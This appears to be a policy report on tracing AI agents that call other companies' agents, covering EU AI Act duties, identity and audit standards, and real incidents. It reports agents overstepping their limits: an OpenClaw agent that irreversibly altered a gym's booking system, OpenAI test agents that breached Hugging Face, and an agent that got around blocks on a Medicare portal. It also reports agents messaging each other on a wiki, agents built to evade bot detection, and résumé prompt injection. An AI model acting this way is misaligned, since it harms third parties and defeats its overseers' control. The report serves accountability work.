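Vendor A can avoid most of the uncertainty by deciding in advance which kinds of subagents the hiring agent may create, which tools each kind may use and how many may run at once. It would then test those combinations and describe them in its assessment. Writing that the agent "may create any subagents it needs" would not give the same protection, because nobody can assess an unlimited set of behaviours. If the log also records each new subagent's template, an entry with an unknown template would alert vendor A to the social media searches on the day they began.

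## Agents that call another company's agent

Vendor A can decide in advance what its own subagents may do and what they must log. It can't do this for vendor C's background-check agent, which runs on vendor C's servers and writes to vendor C's log. An investigator has to combine records from at least two companies to explain the false match.

### The call to vendor C

At 08:41 on 9 March, subagent `c05e18` asks vendor C's agent to check the person named in application 2,318. Suppose both companies have adopted the main proposals from the research papers. The request then contains:

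- the subagent's ID, with vendor A's name and a link to the hiring agent that created it
- vendor A's signature on the ID, and a fresh signature made with the subagent's own key
- a token showing that the employer permits background checks
- the applicant's name and date of birth.

The token comes from what *AI Identity* calls an on-behalf-of flow. The subagent sends its own credential and the employer's token to an authorisation server, which returns a new token that names the employer in one field and the subagent in another.

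Vendor C can verify the signatures and confirm that the permission covers background checks and has not expired. It can't tell whether the date of birth is correct, whether this person really applied for the job, or whether a hidden instruction in a résumé has taken over the subagent. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a draft for internet standards engineers, separates whether the agent may order checks at all from whether the employer is entitled to this person's record, two questions that a single permission can blur.

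When vendor C first deals with vendor A, it must also decide whether the signing key belongs to the real vendor A. Software can fetch the key automatically, but Reece points out that somebody must still link the key to a real company. No mechanism removes that step, though the two companies only need to do it once.

Vendor A could check vendor C's agent in return. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents might exchange IDs before they interact, much as two computers can verify each other before opening an encrypted connection. Vendor A's log would then show which instance of vendor C's agent answered, which would help if vendor C ran several versions and only one matched people carelessly.

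After the call, the two logs overlap only in the middle:

| | Vendor A's log | Vendor C's log |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter's request and the subagent's instructions | Yes | No |
| The name and date of birth | Yes | Yes |
| How vendor C's agent searched and compared records | No | Yes |
| The answer, with reference `C-88214` | Yes | Yes |
| What the subagent did with the answer | Yes | No |

Someone would need both logs to see that the rejection happened because the companies understood "possible match" differently. At vendor C, the phrase might mean that the name fits but the birth year does not, and that a person should look at the record. The subagent was never told this. Vendor C's staff would find a correct answer in their log, and vendor A's staff would find in theirs that the subagent had applied its instruction about serious criminal records.

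The reference number lets an investigator match the two entries, but many companies would struggle to do even this. In a survey that *AI Identity* cites, only 24.4% of organisations said they had full visibility into communications between agents.

### A second hop, to vendor D

Suppose vendor C doesn't hold court records, so its agent calls vendor D's agent, which finds the 2019 fraud conviction.

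Vendor C's agent would normally use vendor C's own credential for this call, because vendor C is vendor D's customer. The employer's token permits checks with vendor C, and vendor D would not recognize it. So vendor D's log shows only that vendor C asked about a name and a date of birth. It does not mention the subagent, vendor A or the employer.

The link to the employer is lost at this step, and vendor C may have good reasons for dropping it. Vendor D doesn't need to know who is hiring, and vendor C may not want a supplier to learn who its customers are. Vendor A may never find out that vendor D exists.

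| Company | Knows who called it | Knows whom it called |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | The employer | Vendor C |
| Vendor C | Vendor A, and perhaps the employer | Vendor D |
| Vendor D | Vendor C | Nobody further |

Only vendor C can connect the rejection to the court search, so the investigator can't link them if vendor C has deleted its log or gone out of business. Even if vendor C cooperates, it might not be able to connect them. Its agent may have handled 300 checks in the same minute without recording which incoming request led to which search. Or it may have used a copy of the conviction record that vendor C bought in January for another customer, in which case vendor D has no entry for 9 March.

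The break also limits whom vendor D can warn. If vendor D discovers that its agent has been merging the records of people with the same name, it can warn vendor C but not the employers that have already rejected someone.

One way to preserve the link is for companies to pass a shared reference number along the chain and each save it in their own logs. An investigator could then ask every company for its entries under that number, and vendor D would not need to know the employer's name. But the number is not proof of permission, and vendor C could drop or change it.

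They could instead pass along a signed chain of permissions, in which each party grants the next no more authority than it has. Vendor D could then verify that the request came from the employer before answering it. Such a chain is much harder to build. Reece wants vendor D to check it without contacting vendor A every time, because contacting vendor A would slow the work down, fail whenever vendor A was offline, and show vendor A where its agents' authority was being used. But if vendor D doesn't contact vendor A, it may not know that the employer withdrew its permission an hour ago.

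### Scam calls across several hosting companies

Linked identifiers could be more useful when several hosting companies are involved, as in the telephone scam in *IDs for AI Systems*. Suppose the scammer's subagents run at three companies. Without links, the call records would seem to show three separate customers. If each subagent's ID pointed to the same original agent, the police could compare a few calls and see that they were all part of one operation.

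This depends on the telephone service receiving the IDs and on the hosting companies keeping their logs until the police obtain a warrant. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a scammer could choose a hosting company that doesn't issue IDs, or run the agents without a hosting company. They suggest that the telephone service could refuse access to agents without an ID.

The links must also be accurate, which is harder to ensure between companies than within one. When an agent opens an account with a second hosting company, that company may know only what the agent says about where it came from. A scammer would omit the original agent or name someone else's. To prevent this, the second company could require a statement signed by the first, but both companies would then need a common format and a reason to trust each other.

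In the hiring case, the subagent called vendor C's agent but did not create it, so an ID that listed only ancestors and descendants would omit the call. Chan and colleagues propose sending an agent's ID with every message to another agent, which would put the subagent's ID in vendor C's log.

They also suggest that a service that receives an ID should show it to the people affected by the agent's actions. Their example is a bank that shows the payee the ID of the agent that made a payment. Nothing currently requires vendors A and C to do this, but if they did, the rejection letter might include the ID of vendor C's agent, and the applicant would learn that vendor C was involved.

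### Provider and deployer in three arrangements

If the hiring round takes place in 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, each company's duties depend on how vendor C's agent became part of the task.

Roles can also change. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
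- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

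#### Vendor C's agent as a component

In the simplest arrangement, vendor A builds background checks into its product and sells the combined product under its own name. Vendor A is the provider, the employer is the deployer and vendor C is a supplier. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat the combined product as one system.

Vendor C might also sell its agent separately as a high-risk recruitment tool. If vendor A rebranded that tool as "Vendor A Screening", vendor A would become its provider too, although the two companies' contract could divide the duties differently. The employer would then deal with one company, but the applicant would be even less likely to discover vendor C, because its name would no longer appear on the product.

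#### A service that the employer chose

If the employer already has an account with vendor C and connects it to the hiring agent, the employer is the deployer of two systems from two providers. Vendor C's agent is probably high-risk if vendor C sells it for evaluating job candidates.

If vendor C sells the agent only for checking tenants, the employer may have changed its purpose by using it on job applicants, and so become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then be responsible for the logging design of software whose inner workings it can't see. If vendor C's terms clearly ruled out recruitment and other high-risk uses, the vendor would not have to hand over its documentation.

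The connection might also count as a substantial modification of the hiring agent if vendor A had not planned for outside background checks and those checks affected the agent's compliance. The employer would then become the provider of the hiring agent as well. A careful employer would therefore ask vendor A which services it has assessed before connecting any others.

#### An agent that the hiring agent found

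In the last arrangement, the usual service is unavailable, so the hiring agent looks for another. It reads vendor C's Agent Card and tells its subagents to order checks from vendor C. Nobody at the employer or vendor A has heard of vendor C, and vendor C may not know that its answers will affect anyone's chance of a job.

The employer is probably still the deployer, because the agent works on its behalf and under its authority. But the employer could argue that vendor A designed the agent to pick its own suppliers. If vendor C's service was not meant for recruitment, it is also hard to decide who changed its purpose, because Article 25(1) refers to companies that modify a system's purpose, and here no person at any company chose to change it.

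| | Component of vendor A's product | Employer's choice | Agent's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the hiring agent | Vendor A | Vendor A, unless the employer substantially modified it | Probably vendor A |
| Provider of the background-check agent | Vendor A for the combined product; vendor C for any version it sells itself | Vendor C, unless the employer changed its purpose | Vendor C, but unclear if the purpose changed |
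| Deployer | Employer | Employer | Probably the employer |
| Likely contract with vendor C | Vendor A's | The employer's | None, or standard online terms |

### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) could give an investigator some help with the component arrangement. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies AI systems, tools, services, components or processes for use in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

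Vendor A could use this agreement to obtain a definition of "possible match", notice of new versions, and vendor C's log entries for any reference number in dispute. Article 25(4) doesn't specifically mention logs, so a supplier in a strong bargaining position might offer much less. The Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for these contracts, and those terms could sensibly include a clause on keeping and sharing logs.

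The duty is harder to apply when vendor C in turn uses vendor D's service. The hiring system arguably uses that service too, but vendor A can't sign an agreement with a company it doesn't know about. Vendor C would be the more natural party to sign one, but Article 25(4) requires that only if vendor C is itself the provider of a high-risk system. Vendor A could close the gap by requiring vendor C to name its suppliers and impose the same terms on them.

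An agent that finds services on its own creates a bigger problem, because vendor A has no agreement in place when the first request goes out. Standard terms that the agent accepts online might count as a written agreement, but they are unlikely to specify the access that vendor A needs. A provider that lets its hiring agent call any service would therefore struggle to comply, and limiting the agent to an approved list is much safer.

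### Why the employer may have nothing from vendor C

The employer must keep logs of the high-risk system it uses, but only those under its control. Vendor C's log is on vendor C's servers, and if vendor C's agent is a separate system, its log isn't part of the hiring agent's log either. The employer could comply fully and still have no information about how the false match arose.

Vendor C has its own duty to keep records only if its agent is high-risk, and a general record-search service might not be. Vendor D's court search is even less likely to be covered. The further down the chain from the employer a record is held, the more its survival depends on contracts, other laws and each company's practices.

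### Article 72(2) and what each provider can analyse

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Under paragraph 2, the monitoring must include, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems.

For vendor A, that could mean comparing vendor C's answers with what the subagents did next. It might discover that the subagents had rejected every applicant with a "possible match", but it couldn't tell how many of those matches were false. Vendor C could estimate that number but doesn't know who was rejected. Together the two vendors could spot the mistake quickly, but Article 72(2) doesn't require them to share their findings.

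In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a 2026 policy brief for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, Nugteren objects that each provider analyses only the interactions its own system encounters, so nobody sees the whole pattern. Nugteren cites an experiment with two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Together they produced software with security flaws in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone, although neither model had violated its safety specifications. Monitoring each model separately could easily have missed the problem.

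Even complete records can be hard to interpret. Nugteren notes that in Zhang and colleagues' study of failures in multi-agent systems, human experts needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the logs. They marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain. An investigator who has vendor A's log but not vendor C's would presumably do worse.

### Standards, purchase terms and shared rules

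Several of Nugteren's recommendations would make the chain easier to follow. One is that the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI support common standards for communication between agents, covering verifiable identifiers, authentication and logging across providers. The logging rules should let an investigator reconstruct the sequence of interactions, and should require more detailed logs, kept for longer, where the risk is greater.

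Nugteren also recommends that the AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, write guidance and templates for purchasing requirements. Under the Act, deployers must monitor high-risk systems, but it gives them no framework for specifying, before they buy, how a system should identify and log other agents. They have no standard way to check this afterwards either.

A template for the hiring agent might require vendor A to:

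- record the identity and reference number of every outside agent that answers a request
- name all background-check services, including their suppliers
- obtain matching log entries from those services during a dispute
- ask before adding a new service.

These purchase terms seem the most useful short-term remedy, since companies could adopt them without a new protocol. They would particularly help small employers, which have little power to negotiate their own. They work less well when the agent finds a service for itself, because vendor C will not have signed anything. Common technical standards would help more in that case, but only if vendors C and D both used them.

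Nugteren would also extend Article 50 so that people learn when several agents have contributed to an output. The Commission's draft transparency guidelines from May 2026 cover an agent that deals with a person, but not several agents that contribute to one output. Such a notice would give the applicant a reason to ask about other companies, and it would be more useful if it named those companies.

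Nugteren recommends testing these ideas in pilots before writing them into rules. That seems wise for identifiers, whose formats are still changing, but employers don't need to wait to ask their vendors for better logs.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, explains why the same controls can't work everywhere. It divides deployments into three tiers:

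- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as vendor A does with the hiring agent and its subagents. It can simply order them all to use the same log format.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules. Vendors A and C might both join a marketplace that required them to exchange identifiers and save shared reference numbers.
- In an open environment, agents meet through public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. The hiring agent would be in this tier if it found vendor C on the internet.

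A company should first identify its system's tier, then choose controls it can apply there. In more open tiers, more of the controls depend on shared rules and infrastructure. Gradient Institute lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

One approach to open environments is to restrict what the agent may do. Vendor A could limit the hiring agent to services it has contracts with, which would move the task back into the federated tier. The agent might then have to wait when its usual service was unavailable, but an investigator would know where to look for the rest of the record.

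### How far identity standards have got

The OpenID Foundation's 2025 paper is most useful for the first handoff. The kind of token it supports would show vendor C both the employer and the agent. *AI Identity* describes this approach as only a partial solution, partly because of how it would obtain human consent. When an agent needs permission and the user is away, the identity provider sends a request to the user's device. That could work for an occasional large payment, but not for thousands of background checks.

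NIST's project starts with agents inside a single enterprise, so its first round would leave out vendor C. *AI Identity* also notes that the agency's concept paper has no implementation guidance. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative to develop standards that would let different agents work together.

Much of the detailed work on chains between companies is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and a working group may later adopt it. Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them, so a draft's existence is weak evidence that companies will ever use it.

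#### WIMSE and OAuth

The IETF's WIMSE group works on how running programs identify themselves across systems. Its draft on workload credentials was in a last round of group comments by July 2026, according to IETF meeting notes, with the aim of finishing before the November meeting. Such a credential would help vendor C verify the subagent, but would not by itself show who had authorised the background check.

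AIMS, a broader design, combines these credentials with OAuth and links each agent to a human or organisational owner. In April, *AI Identity* described it as an individual submission whose security section was still unwritten. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, now describes it as part of the WIMSE group's work. This is progress, but AIMS is still a draft.

The OAuth group has been asking whether its old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the group held a series of online meetings on such questions starting in September, and warns that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard. Among the many proposals, two unrelated ones are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's version now contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan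 Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. Vendors A and C could each adopt a different AAuth and be unable to read each other's credentials.

#### AUDIT

The proposed AUDIT work, short for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, comes closest to what an investigator needs. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user wants a refund but can't tell which of the three agents was at fault.

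Under the proposal, each party records its own part. The user's system records the request and any approvals, each agent records its decisions and delegations, and each service records what it did. A shared "audit context" travels with the requests and connects the records. It includes a trace identifier, references to earlier events, and the names of the acting party and the party it is acting for.

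In the hiring case, the context would start with the recruiter's request and pass through vendors A and C to vendor D. An investigator could then put the four parties' records in order without relying on vendor C alone to connect them. Existing tracing formats could carry part of this information, but Kühlewind and Birkholz say the formats need new fields for identity, delegation and authorisation.

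A separate company could store the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz favour keeping the store separate from the agent because an agent's records of itself can't prove to a third party what happened if the operator denies it. Alternatively, each agent could send copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with. This requires more trust in the operators, but vendor A might still have a copy of vendor C's entry after vendor C deleted the original.

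The scheme fails if a company in the middle removes the context. The scheme also makes it easier to build detailed profiles of the people behind the agents. Flanagan notes that no participant necessarily needs all the information about what a user wanted, and asks who might be able to combine it. For the background check, Vendor D would often need only a random trace number and the name of the previous company, not the recruiter's request.

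AUDIT is at a much earlier stage than WIMSE. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session on the subject. The IETF declined the request in July, but a session took place in San Francisco in November as a "birds of a feather" meeting, a format for exploring whether a topic deserves a working group. The IETF agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of particular solutions.

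### Proof of authorisation at the third hop

In April 2026, *AI Identity* concluded that no deployed protocol could prove cryptographically which person had authorised a particular agent to take a particular action at the third or fourth hop. In the hiring case, the recruiter's authority passes to the hiring agent, then to the subagent, then to vendor C's agent (the third hop) and finally to vendor D's agent (the fourth).

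Some newer drafts address this. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes that every request contain one identifier for the agent and another for the person or organisation accountable for it. Each agent's records would form a hash chain, which could be linked to other agents' chains. If all the companies used it, an investigator could start from vendor D's entry and look up the owner of the calling agent.

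But the design would require every company to adopt a new protocol, and showing an owner's identifier with each request would reveal more than vendor D needs to know. The design also treats a missing link as evidence of forgery or omission, so an honest company that lost some records could be wrongly suspected. Hood submitted the draft individually in June 2026, and it was due to expire on 3 December.

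Reece's August draft supports the April conclusion, finding that no widely deployed mechanism lets one organisation verify such a chain from another without contacting the organisation where it began. Its test differs slightly from the one in *AI Identity* because the mechanism must also handle withdrawn permissions and produce records that companies can combine. A system that checked with vendor A every time would fail Reece's test even if it gave vendor C a reliable answer.

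Reece lists ten requirements for a solution but doesn't propose one. A solution "must" meet most of them, but it only "should" produce records that companies can combine into a full account. Engineers could therefore produce a protocol that helps vendor D decide whether to answer a request but is much less useful to an investigator a year later.

One of the stricter requirements could help the applicant. An employer could specify that a person must approve certain actions when they happen, and no agent further along the chain could remove that condition. Each approval would cover one specific action, so a recruiter couldn't approve 200 checks with one click, though it wouldn't prove that the recruiter had read the details. Reece also assumes that the agent has no other way to act. If the hiring agent could log in to vendor C's website with the recruiter's saved password, even a flawless chain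 of permissions would contain no information about checks it ordered that way.

The April claim therefore still seems correct for systems in use, although proposed designs now address the problem. It may overstate the problem for vendor C. Vendor A runs both the hiring agent and the subagent, so it can vouch for the first two hops, and vendor C needs to trust only one outside company. The serious gap begins at vendor D, which has no relationship with vendor A or the employer.

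An investigator can also trace a chain of requests afterwards, even if no protocol could have proved it at the time. If vendors A, C and D all saved the same reference number and answered the investigator's questions, the investigator could use their logs to establish who asked whom for what. Without that number, the investigator depends on vendor C's log, which the AI Act may not have required vendor C to keep.

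## Adoption, evasion and use in real incidents

Most standards for tracing agents across companies are still drafts, but developers already have simpler ways to make an agent recognisable. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counted how many developers use them. It examined 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. Twelve are chat products, 13 are platforms for building business agents, and five operate a web browser. All are general-purpose, so a specialised product such as vendor A's hiring agent would not qualify.

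### How many agents identify themselves

| What the Index found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Publishes a stable name and a range of internet addresses | 7 |
| Looks like a person using the Chrome browser | 6 |
| Signs its requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Has no documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Can watermark the media it generates | 3 |
| Shows users a detailed trace of its actions and reasoning | 10 |
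| Shows summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| Offers no usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |

The name is a "user agent" string, a line of text that identifies the calling program to a website. Names are easy to copy, but a website can check whether a request came from one of the published addresses, so the addresses matter more. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests.

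The six agents that resemble Chrome users may not be designed to deceive, because an agent that works inside a person's own browser has that browser's name and that person's IP address. But some developers market this resemblance. Browser Use, for example, advertises an agent that browses "like a human" and gets past systems that block bots.

Perplexity publishes names for its bots, but Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic names to evade blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant. That argument is fair for reading a public page but weaker for a purchase or a job application, where the other party may need to know whom to contact if the software makes a mistake.

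Platforms for business agents generally leave disclosure to their customers, so in the hiring case the employer might be responsible for telling applicants about the agent. Staufer and colleagues also point out that the platform and the customer build the agent together, and neither can fully see what the other contributed.

The figures on traces cover what users can see. A company may keep fuller records than it shows, and a trace on a screen may disappear when the session ends. For many of the business platforms, public documents did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

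Staufer and colleagues also relied on public information for the Index and did not test how the agents behave. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The 21 agents without a documented disclosure practice may therefore include some that do disclose. The counts are almost a year old, and more developers may sign requests by now. Still, the counts are better evidence than surveys in which organisations describe their own practices.

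### Agents without a hosting company

A person can run an agent on their own computer or on rented servers without a hosting company. The model may run there too. Otherwise, the agent sends its prompts to a lab, which may record the model's inputs and outputs but does not control the agent or know everything it did.

In 2026, a Melbourne resident who had been experimenting with OpenClaw, an agent that people can run themselves, asked it to book a popular early-morning gym class, according to CybersecAsia's *First autonomous agentic attack documented in Australia* (2026). The agent altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this, as the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) notes in a warning about the case.

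The agent's owner apparently told ABC News about the incident, so nobody had to trace the agent. If the owner had said nothing, the member who lost a place would have had to persuade the gym to investigate, and the gym might have found only that another member's account had changed the booking.

Researchers have proposed several ways to reach agents like this. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, suggests working through cloud companies, because anyone who runs agents on a large scale needs a lot of computing power and will often rent it. A cloud company could check the identity of its largest customers and require them to use agent identifiers. This might catch a scammer with 10,000 agents, but not the gym-goer, whose agent needs only one computer. A scammer could also buy hardware, split the work among several cloud companies so that each sees a small customer, or choose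 a country with laxer rules. A cloud company normally knows who pays for a server, but it would have to inspect customers' private data to learn what an agent is doing there.

Online services could instead refuse agents without identifiers or, as Chan and colleagues prefer, slow them down. This works wherever the agent runs, since even an agent on a home computer must contact a gym's website to book a class. But the service must first recognise that the visitor is an agent. An agent that resembles a Chrome user can avoid the restriction, and stricter restrictions give developers more reason to make their agents look human. A local gym, unlike Amazon, can't afford to detect such agents and threaten their makers with lawsuits.

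The third proposal, free automated certificates, would make it easier for honest users to comply. Let's Encrypt issues free certificates to websites automatically. Its software gives the applicant a small technical task that only someone who controls the web address can complete, then issues a certificate that expires within months. A similar service could let a home user's agent prove that it holds a particular key. The gym could then recognise the agent on its next visit and block it.

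Such a certificate would not reveal who owns the agent, just as a Let's Encrypt certificate shows that somebody controls a web address but not whether that person is honest. Linking the agent to a person would take something more, such as Estonia's planned agent code. Free certificates would work best if services slowed down agents without them, because honest users could then avoid the delay without paying. Someone who wants to stay hidden could still imitate a human or borrow another person's account.

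### The breach at Hugging Face

In the two best-known incidents of 2026, the agents ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure. These cases should have been relatively easy to trace because OpenAI, unlike a home user, had security staff and detailed records.

Agents in one of OpenAI's internal security tests compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

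OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems, but staff did not at first connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of its own breach. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes this exchange as the point when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

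Identifying the source therefore took seven days from the end of the attack and four from Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI made the connection, but needed Hugging Face's records as well as its own. Press reports support this order of events. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. An August article in Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI apparently learned of the outside breach from Hugging Face's disclosure.

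A public identifier would probably have made little difference, because the agents were using credentials that belonged to Hugging Face's users, and an agent acting under someone else's name is unlikely to attach its own ID. Requiring an ID with every request would also have shut out the many legitimate users of ordinary programs.

Separate identities for agents inside OpenAI might have helped more. Many research agents shared one credential for an internal software store, so OpenAI could not tell from the credential which agent had done what. It began removing the credential from new work in early July. But OpenAI could already trace some of the activity. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff followed up an alert and linked suspicious behaviour to the same kind of security test. The company misjudged how serious this was, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need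 to stop. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

A duty to keep logs would not have changed the result, because a week later both companies still had the records they needed. A duty to share evidence might have changed it, however. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the case shows a need for better information-sharing requirements. For instance, if Hugging Face had found the OpenAI server's name by 16 July, a phone call might have identified the source four days earlier.

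Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts, but on 30 July it still had to correct its account of a third party's role. The maintainers of ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, had no part in OpenAI's deployment of it. An unknown party had set up an outside test application and labelled it "CyberGym", the name of a different project. An unverified label can mislead investigators much as a spoofed ID can.

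### The Medicare portal

The second incident took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent that had the task of researching medical spending obtained non-public data from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November:

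| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent obtains data from the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
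| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI identified the source from its own records, in a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Nothing in the timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the breach before the email arrived.

If the agent's requests had included a signed OpenAI identifier, Services Australia could have traced them quickly once it noticed a problem, but most of the delay came before then. An identifier could have led to earlier detection if the portal had been set to flag unusual requests from known agents, although monitoring traffic that closely might have revealed the breach even without an identifier.

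Keeping logs made much more difference. OpenAI found the incident in August because it still had its records from June. If it had deleted them after 30 days, a common period for customers' data, the evidence would have been gone by 19 July and perhaps nobody would have known. The AI Act's six-month minimum would have been ample, but it covers only high-risk systems and would not have applied here. Services Australia also could not have checked OpenAI's account against the portal's logs if it had deleted them after 60 days.

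People still disagreed about what the agent had done, which shows why independent checking matters. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. On 25 September, Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived copies of the website suggested the agent might only have followed the site's own directions. Neither OpenAI nor the government had published the agent's activity logs, which could have helped to settle the question. Three days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that its models had accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to. The statement settled who was responsible, but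 not whether the access should be called a hack.

Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record of the incident and its email, and neither identifiers nor logs could have shortened that wait. A government review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but this did not create a reporting duty or set a date for one (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

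#### Tracing by outsiders

Outside researchers have also linked agents to OpenAI without any formal identifiers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents had been leaving messages for one another on a German wiki. About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to known OpenAI addresses viewed the site, and the researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down.

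The account names are weak evidence by themselves, since anyone could have chosen them to embarrass OpenAI. They make a reasonable case when combined with the visits and their timing, but the researchers were lucky that the agents didn't pick ordinary names, which would have left them with much less evidence.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, studied attempts in May and June to get data from several institutions. Using public records from a website-scanning service, it connected them with groups of agents that researchers had already attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI told Martin that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing, and that the review would take months. Outsiders can therefore sometimes identify the company responsible, but only that company's records can show which agent acted and what its instructions were.

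### Serious incidents under Article 73

The EU's AI Act already contains a reporting duty with deadlines. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one in which the system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
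- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where relevant, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and finish it later. The provider must also investigate the incident, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it informs the authorities.

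The duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. It would not have covered the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents, which involved agents in internal tests and not high-risk systems on the EU market. If the duty had applied to the Medicare incident, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, counting from 12 August. That is two weeks before it sent the email. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because it is counted from when a company becomes aware of the incident.

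#### Several partial reports

The article works poorly for incidents that involve several companies' agents, because each provider reports on its own system. Suppose vendor C's agent matches people mainly by name, so it produces many more false matches for an ethnic minority in which a few surnames are very common. The subagents treat every possible match as certain, and hundreds of people from that minority lose the chance of a job. If this breaks the EU's anti-discrimination rules, it could count as a serious incident.

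Vendor A would report that its subagents had rejected too many applicants from one group. If Vendor C's agent is high-risk and Vendor C knows that anyone lost a job, it would report that the agent had produced doubtful matches. Vendor D, which supplied the court records, might have no duty to report. An authority could receive two reports with different dates, product names and descriptions, and have no obvious reason to connect them.

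It might also receive none, because each provider has to judge whether its own system caused the harm. Vendor C can point out that it labelled every match as only "possible", and vendor A that its subagents followed their instructions about criminal records, so each could honestly conclude that the other's system was the cause.

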